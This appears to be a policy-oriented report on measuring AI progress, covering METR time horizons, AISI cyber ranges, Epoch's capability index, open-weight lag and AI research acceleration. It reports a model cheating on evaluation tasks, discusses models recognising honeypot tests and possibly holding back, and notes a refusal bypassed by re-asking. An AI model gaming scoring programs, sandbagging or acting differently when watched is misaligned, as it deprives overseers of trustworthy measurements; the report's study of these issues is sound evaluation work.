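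The interval for Mythos Preview ends lower, at 55 hours, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy. Both upper ends lie well beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so they depend on the assumed shape of the success curve, not on METR's observations at those lengths.

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber suite ran out of hard enough tasks in the same way. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the institute has timed people on only a few of the six longest. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute said its tasks were too short to show how sharply the newest models' reliability would fall on longer work, so it could not properly estimate the slope of the curve either.

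Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's suite is exhausted only at 50% success and has plenty of headroom at 80%. He has a point, since Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about four hours and the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. But four hours is only two doublings short of 16 hours. At the 4.2 months per doubling that the UK institute calculated from METR's 80% results, the headroom would last about eight months. The 80% figure is also more sensitive than the 50% figure to how METR fits the curve. Marcus's objection doesn't apply to the British cyber suite, where the best models had reached the limit at 80% as well.

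Once a suite runs out of hard tasks, evaluators can often still rank the models. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that ranking may be all that benchmarks in general can do. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but a small increase in score could reflect a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. If so, scores can't show how fast AI is progressing. The time horizon was an attempt to solve this problem by using hours of human work as the scale. That scale ends at the suite's longest tasks, so beyond them METR can report that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6 but not by how much.

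### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR's *Featured Research* lists under 26 June 2026, gave three very different horizons, depending on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated. The last column compares each horizon with the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, which came out 141 days earlier.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Implied doubling time |
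|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | No growth |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 55 days |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Under 32 days |

A small example shows how the gap can become so large. Suppose a model tries ten hard tasks, solves three properly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 60% if they discard those attempts, and 80% if they count cheating as success. With a slope of 0.6, a model with an 80% success rate on these tasks has a horizon about 13 times as long as one with a 30% success rate.

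None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have done the work properly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success gives credit for fooling a scoring program, which is not the skill the task was meant to test. Discarding the attempts inflates the score if a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, because this removes its likely failures and keeps its successes.

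The usual advice to choose one rule for a trend and keep to it works only while cheating is rare or steady. If older models seldom cheated, the rule hardly affects their time horizons but can change the newest model's by a factor of more than 20, and ministers will ask about the newest model. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. A government that needs a number should ask for all three and treat the gap between them as a sign that the suite can't currently measure the model's time horizon.

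### When the budget decides the result

A token budget can hide saturation. Under the UK AI Security Institute's token cap, GPT-5.5 fell short on only one of the six longest cyber tasks, and without the cap it solved that one every time too. The cap therefore keeps the time horizon measurable even though the tasks have become too easy. The trend line then shows what models can do on a limited token budget. That is useful, but a minister worried about a well-funded attacker needs to know what models can do with a larger one.

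Evaluators can run each model at several token budgets to see whether its score levels off. If it does, the tasks are limiting the model. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluators' token limit is constraining it, and the published figure is a lower bound. On its simulated networks, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the usual cap, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

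METR's main time-horizon series uses its own scaffolds, so a change in commercial ones could also raise what users can do without moving the chart. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from commercial coding scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR had already described time-horizon measurements with both in a February 2026 note, listed in its *Notes*, although the post criticises METR for not testing them.

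### Longer tasks and METR's November update

The same post called for METR to add tasks of 16 hours to five days, and raised the question of why it had added so few. One likely reason is the amount of human work they require. At eight hours a day, a five-day task takes 40 hours. Three successful human attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take 6,000 hours, more than twice the human work METR used for its original suite. The real total would be higher, because many attempts at long tasks fail.

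The new tasks wouldn't stay useful for long, either. Going from 16 to 40 hours is only 1.3 doublings, which would take less than six months at the rate METR has measured since 2023. METR released a larger suite in January 2026, and Mythos Preview reached the suite's limit that spring.

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. They evaluated public models and extended the time-horizon chart instead of abandoning it. Newsroom America reports that the times humans take to complete the new, longer tasks are estimates.

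Estimating how long tasks take people is much cheaper than timing them, but the estimates can be wrong by a factor of four. That is two doublings, or almost nine months of progress at METR's rate since 2023. Random errors would partly cancel out over many tasks, but consistently overestimating the longest tasks would make the trend too steep.

METR also added tasks that require judgement, partly because its older ones favour the skills that developers find easiest to train. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. A suite of only checkable tasks could therefore show rapid progress while other skills improved slowly.

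A judgement task can't show the pace of progress if every model scores zero, just as a test can't if every model gets full marks. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The first useful one would be an important event, but to measure a rate, METR would need to give partial credit, for instance by grading how close each design came to being useful.

Besides the time horizon, the update includes an index called MCI. Kinniment and colleagues explain how they model MCI in one appendix and report diagnostic checks on the time horizon in another. A second measure is useful when the first is near its limit, provided it draws on results that still separate the best models.

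Joining horizons from the old and new test suites on one chart is risky. The January change of suite alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a chart that used old values up to GPT-5 and new values afterwards would have shown a false jump equal to almost three months of progress. The safe method is to run several older models on the new suite and start the new line with those results.

Each change of suite makes this harder. Some of the models that METR did not re-estimate in January were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. METR also left out models that were far from the frontier at release, since they would hardly affect the trend. As companies withdraw more old models, fewer can be rerun to compare one suite with the next. Policymakers should treat the November results as a new series wherever METR has not rerun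 older models on the new tasks.

METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the experts below that budget and more expensive above it.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which cost roughly $2,500. Six AI models each tried to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

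This measure has plenty of room to rise, and it separated older models from newer ones. But it covers a single project, and METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. The contest is also public, so a future model may have learned from later winning entries, in which case a longer expenditure horizon would partly reflect memory of them.

### AISI's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute has responded to the same problem by setting longer exercises. Its two "cyber ranges" are simulated company networks on which a model starts with access and must carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, has seven, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

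The first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs, as did GPT-5.5. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. Ten runs are too few to show much, because even if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would succeed in at least three more runs than the older one about one time in eight. "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of an improvement, since no model had completed it before and the newer version did so in three of ten runs.

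The institute also measures the average number of steps a model completes on the longer network. This gives more information than the completion rate, because a model that regularly completes 25 of the 32 steps is clearly ahead of one that stops at ten, even if neither ever finishes.

The institute has only two networks, so it doesn't use them to estimate time horizons, and its success counts can't give a doubling time. Neither network has active defenders, so a success doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected company. The institute is building new networks and adding defences, which will make the tests harder and more realistic. However, scores on defended and undefended networks aren't comparable, so the institute will need to test older and newer models on the same version to compare them.

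### Models that recognise tests

A test gives a misleading result if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. In a November 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 36 capability tests and 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake, or that a task was a honeypot, designed to tempt them to misbehave.

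This problem is most serious for alignment tests. If newer models behave well because they recognise the honeypot, the measured rate of misbehaviour will fall even if they would misbehave just as often in real use.

The effect on capability trends is less clear. The study shows that models can tell one kind of test from another, but not that they try less hard on capability tests. A model that recognised a capability test would still get an accurate score if it did its best, but its score would be too low if it held back because it expected a high score to bring restrictions. Recognition could also raise scores if it led a model to look for weaknesses in the scoring program. Because recognition is increasing, any such effect would grow over time and distort the measured rate of progress. Evaluators can check for this by giving models the same task in a more realistic and a less realistic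 setting. If the difference between the two scores grows with each generation of models, part of the trend comes from recognition.

### Models that the public has not seen

Most public trends leave out the strongest models at any given time, because companies use new models internally before they release them. Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones). Testing adds further delay. METR warns that it may measure a model only some time after release, or not at all.

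A constant delay, like a constant error in elicitation, leaves the measured rate unchanged, but a growing delay makes progress look slower than it is. If the delay rises from two months to six over a year, the public sees only eight months of progress in those 12 months, and a true doubling time of four months looks like six.

Anthropic's own capability scores show how much the missing models can matter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after, but that the internal models rule this out. Infobae reported that Anthropic put its acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR's figure was 1.9 because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

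The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small next to METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the unreleased models are evidence of a faster pace, but not proof. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders also can't check the calculation.

Governments could correct for part of this delay without seeing the models. If developers disclosed when they first used each model internally, an institute could plot the model's score at both that date and its release date. The gap between the two lines would show whether the delay was growing, although the strongest models would still be missing until someone tested them.

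## Capability indices and time lags

Most AI tests saturate within one to three years, so a single test can't show progress over a longer period. A capability index combines results from many tests into one score per model, and the series can continue as harder tests replace those that are too easy. The main public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 tests. Another index is METR's MCI. Globaia notes that METR's assessment of Anthropic used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

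### How the index joins different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has an ability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- *C* is the model's ability.
- *D* is the test's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- *α* (alpha) is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. It is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

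METR's success curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. Ho and colleagues estimate it from the models' scores alone, so they need models that have taken more than one test. Suppose three models have these results:

| | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | Not tested | 73% |

If both tests have a slope of 0.2 and the older one has a difficulty of 100, Model A's score of 50% on the older test means its ability is also 100. Model B's 88% on the same test puts it ten points higher, at 110. B scored 12% on the newer test, so that test's difficulty must be ten points above B's ability, at 120. Model C's 73% on the newer test puts its ability five points above that difficulty, at 125. C is therefore 25 points ahead of A on the index, although the two never took the same test.

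The comparison depends entirely on Model B. If B had scored 20% on the newer test, the estimated difficulty would fall to about 117 and C's ability to 122, with no change in C's result. Real data have many more links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, including only models with results on at least four tests. A program then found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results.

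The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every value would fit equally well. Epoch AI therefore has to choose reference points for the scale, and its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Google DeepMind paid for the original research and two of its staff took part. This is a possible conflict of interest because the index ranks Google's models. But Epoch owns the index and has published the code, so outsiders can check the calculation.

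### The pace since 2023

The table shows some of the models that set a record on the index, with scores rounded to the nearest point.

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169* |
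| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174* |

The asterisks mark scores from a new statistical method that Epoch adopted in November 2026.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to September 2026, found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six points a year for other models.

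The two analyses agree on the recent pace but differ on when it began. An acceleration starting in April 2024 would predate OpenAI's first reasoning models by five months, so those models couldn't have caused it. But the date may be a product of the method. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as faster growth. A fitted line that can change slope but can't jump will tend to bend too early on such data.

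A bend in the trend line is also weak evidence of acceleration by itself. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with steady progress, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The case for a real acceleration is stronger because Epoch found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including METR's time horizon. However, these three measures are not fully independent, since a developer could raise all of them by training its models harder on the kinds of tasks that tests contain.

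Claude Fable 5.2 may be a sign of still faster growth. The trend line Epoch fitted before Astra came out predicts a record score of 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of that trend, at the very top of the interval, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that it is just one data point. The change of method adds some doubt, although it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

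### What a point means

The zero on the capability scale is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so ratios of scores are meaningless. Fable 5.2 scored 174 and GPT-5 scored 150, but this does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable.

One way to interpret a difference in index points is to compare the models' scores on individual tests. Epoch AI lists these scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which fix the scale and are 20 points apart. On a mock version of an American mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 87%, a gap of 80 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, they scored 1% and 25%, a gap of 24 percentage points.

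Analysts can also convert index points into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between their ability estimates and METR's horizons (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On Epoch's scale, their formula implies that the horizon doubles with every four or five points, or about every four months at the current pace. The conversion is more reliable for the overall trend than for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost identical index scores, but Opus 4.5's horizon is about 50% longer on METR's larger suite.

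A single index can't describe every skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on the coding test SWE-bench than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch's general index also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and excludes a model's speed and price. A minister worried about cyber-attacks would do better with an index of cyber tests, which Epoch also produces.

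Small differences between models are easier to interpret as probabilities than as index points. Epoch's new method gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The first comparison is too close to justify a policy that depends on which model is more capable.

### Why past scores move

Each time Epoch adds a test or a model, it re-estimates the whole index, so a model's score can change long after its release. The table compares three editions of the index.

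| Model | Data to December 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.5 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.7 | 153.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not yet released | 156.6 | 154.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Not yet released | 159.4 | 161.7 |

In the first edition, from Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by May it was slightly behind. Changes of one or two points hardly affect a trend over several years, but they can matter when comparing recent models, because two points represent almost two months of progress.

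Scores for new models and difficulty estimates for new tests are the most likely to change. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models had yet scored well on them. The index delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. If the best models solved nearly everything in all 41 tests, their scores would be as uncertain as METR's longest time horizons.

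Anyone quoting a score should give the date of the edition it comes from, and should calculate rates only from scores in the same edition.

### The open-weight lag

Governments also want to know how soon a capability will spread beyond the companies that first develop it. One measure is the open-weight lag, the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of the first open-weight model to match it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can then run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it.

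To calculate it, the UK AI Security Institute took each leading closed model in turn, found the first open one with an equal or higher score, and counted the months between their release dates. Several estimates now exist:

| Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 4 months |
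| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | METR's time-horizon tasks | 8 months (upper bound) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The July figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the October 2026 figure from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

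The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is a good example because it has results on four measures. On each, the lag is the time since a closed model first did about as well or better.

| Test | Closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
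| AISI's simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

The first figure is from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the last uses the scores in Epoch's September edition.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested two reasons why the lag was longer on METR's tasks than on the Artificial Analysis index. Developers behind the frontier may train their models more heavily for well-known tests, or open models may be worse at long, multi-step tasks. The cyber results fit the second explanation, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on the 32-step network attack than on short tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few networks and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it planned poorly.

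The measured lag between closed and open models also depends on the direction of counting. Epoch's September edition gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0. The first open model to match it was GLM-5.1, with 150.9, exactly eight months later. Counting back from GLM-5.1, the first closed model to score at least 150.9 was Gemini 3 Pro, four and a half months earlier. Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so counting forward usually finds a slightly better open model, which lengthens the lag, while counting back usually finds a slightly better closed model, which shortens it.

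Estimated lags can also be too short because open models have not yet matched some closed models. In Epoch's September data, no open model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro almost six months after its release. An average that covers only matched models leaves out cases like this, which may turn out to have the longest lags.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, but the average lag on Epoch's general index rose from three months to four over roughly the same period. AISI also warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

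### How long a restriction buys

A legislator who considers restricting access to a dangerous capability needs to know how long the restriction would work. They can estimate this from a lag in months, but not from a gap of eight points. If an open model will match a closed one eight months after the closed model's release, and a law restricting the closed model takes effect three months after that release, the law can limit access to the capability for at most five months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for people who defend computer systems, but every estimate in the table is shorter than the year that a business may need to replace old software.

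The legislator wants to know when a capability that exists today will be freely available, so the count should start at the closed model and run forward to the first open model that matches it. Counting back from open models tends to give too short a lag. The lag should also come from tests of the capability in question. For a law on cyber-attacks, the lag of four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests is more relevant than the four-month lag on a general index.

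The lag could change after a law is passed. The UK AI Security Institute lists several things that affect it, including how much computing power developers of open models can get and whether they keep publishing their best models. For example, a government might lengthen the lag by limiting the supply of chips, and a leading developer could immediately reduce it to zero by releasing its best model openly.

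When the lag ends, the capability may also cost less. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.2 got equally far. Safeguards were little obstacle. One of the two open models AISI tested occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch report that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The researchers ran the test offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome.

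## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Analysts who extrapolate a doubling time assume that research will continue at the same pace. But AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments, so each generation of models may help produce the next one sooner. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If AI made research twice as fast and the doubling time fell to two months, the horizon would grow 64-fold.

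The AI research speed-up is the factor by which using AI speeds up the development of new AI. Measuring it directly would be useful because a fitted trend line is slow to show a change of pace.

Some people use the term recursive self-improvement only for full automation. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its successor without human intervention. But progress can accelerate well before that. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

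Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research 30% faster, but each doubling requires 20% more research than the last. Each doubling then takes 1.2 / 1.3 = 0.92 times as long as the one before, so if the first took six months, the sixth would take about four. If each doubling instead made research 20% faster and the next required 30% more research, each would take 8% longer than the one before. Progress would then slow even as AI sped up research more and more.

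### From a share of the work to the pace of progress

Companies publish figures for how much of the work AI does and how much time it saves on a task. Neither figure is the speed-up of overall progress. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The project now takes 50 days for the other work and five for the coding, so it is 100 / 55 = 1.8 times as fast. In general:

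speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / g)

- *s* is the share of working time that AI affects.
- *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up that share.

Even if the coding took no time at all, the other work would still take 50 days, so the speed-up could not exceed two.

This formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they may do more of the tasks that AI has sped up. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an Anthropic researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. A standard economic formula that allows for such changes gives a speed-up of *g* to the power *s*, which is √10, or about 3.2, in the example.

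Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic assumptions to interpret Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The formula above gives a doubling if coding is a third of the work, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and he noted that others at METR disagree with him. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". With a fourfold gain, the same formula gives 1.6.

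Researchers who get twice as much done won't necessarily improve models twice as fast, because they also need computing power for experiments and training. If work and computing power mattered equally, doubling the work alone would speed up progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. So if eight times as much code led to twice as much research, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. The exact numbers depend on how much each input is assumed to matter, but the gain usually shrinks at each step from code to research to progress.

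### Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings could affect the whole series.

If the 26% is a share of working time, the first formula gives a speed-up of at most 1.35, even if Claude did all of that work instantly. Any larger effect must come from AI's help with the other 74%, which this figure doesn't measure. The share also can't keep growing at the same rate, since it rose at least 26-fold in six months and can now only about quadruple before reaching 100%.

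Other Anthropic figures measure performance on individual tasks. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. In another test, models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast the following April. This is a large gain on one kind of problem, but by the reasoning above it is weak evidence of how much sooner Anthropic will finish its next model.

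OpenAI's agents had doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks to 46% by October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives success rates by kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate to agents. If researchers delegated equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks, with success rates of 79% and 25%, the average success rate would be 52%. If three quarters of the tasks were monitoring, the average would be about 66%, even if the agents had not improved. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem but would be less like OpenAI's actual work.

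The amount of work that agents do has grown much faster than their success rates. In October, OpenAI researchers typically ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI cautioned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

OpenAI's own capability scores support this caution. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's figure for the best models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is less than 1.2 times Epoch's, but this ratio is only a rough guide to OpenAI's acceleration because the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

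According to thezvi, OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this could help people understand and pace progress. A base model is a language model before the training that turns it into an assistant. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight.

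This measure needs no human baseline, scaffold or judge. It also changes smoothly, whereas a success rate can stay at zero for years and then rise suddenly. But it would miss most gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after base training. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so companies would need a common method to make their scores comparable.

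### Asking the researchers

Staff estimates of the speed-up are much higher than any found in the capability scores. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At that rate, what used to be an eight-hour day's work would take 40 minutes, assuming the same mix of tasks. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress.

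Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, means AI is as useful as having every employee work four hours in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, not AI assistance, in a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* by forecastingaifutures.

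A survey can ask people to compare AI with something more concrete, such as staff or computing power. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were up to 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, the remaining six are each about 1.7 times as productive with agents as without them. The answer about computing power implies a factor of about 1.4. Both factors are far below 12, though they still rest on opinions about a hypothetical choice.

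METR (2026) also surveyed people about how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated that it multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Those findings came from a METR trial that compared software developers working with and without AI. The trial has become difficult to repeat. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, a note republished by Conffab, METR explained that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If these are the developers AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the speed-up. METR also couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on each task when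 they ran several agents at once.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay for the work but provided free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

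According to passages of the assessment quoted by thezvi, METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, amounts of code, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores.

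Three of those models finished training between July and October. METR dated each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. It estimated that Anthropic's capability index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is already wide for planning. If time horizons used to double every four months, they grew eightfold a year. If they keep pace with the index, they would now grow about 23-fold a year at the lower end of the interval and about 340-fold at the upper end. The interval also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

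METR's overall conclusion also draws on the interviews and other internal evidence. Most staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had previously considered a marked acceleration unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power.

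The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the rate has doubled and AI provides 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

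Anthropic's warning threshold is a twofold acceleration of research. Benzinga (2026) reported on the company's public risk report in August, in which Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed. Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating. According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated the speedup at just below twofold in the private version of the report and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version.

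In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

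The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish a speedup of 1.97 times from one of 2. The result also depends on whether the current pace of research is compared with last year's pace or with what it would be without AI. Comparing with last year overstates AI's effect if the company also hired more people, and understates it if progress would have slowed without AI. A threshold needs to specify which comparison applies and what the company must do when the uncertainty interval includes the threshold.

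### How sceptics read the evidence

One reason for doubt is that, as METR warns, Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first is right, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. If the second is right, the lower figure partly reflects how other companies train their models and is weaker evidence about Anthropic.

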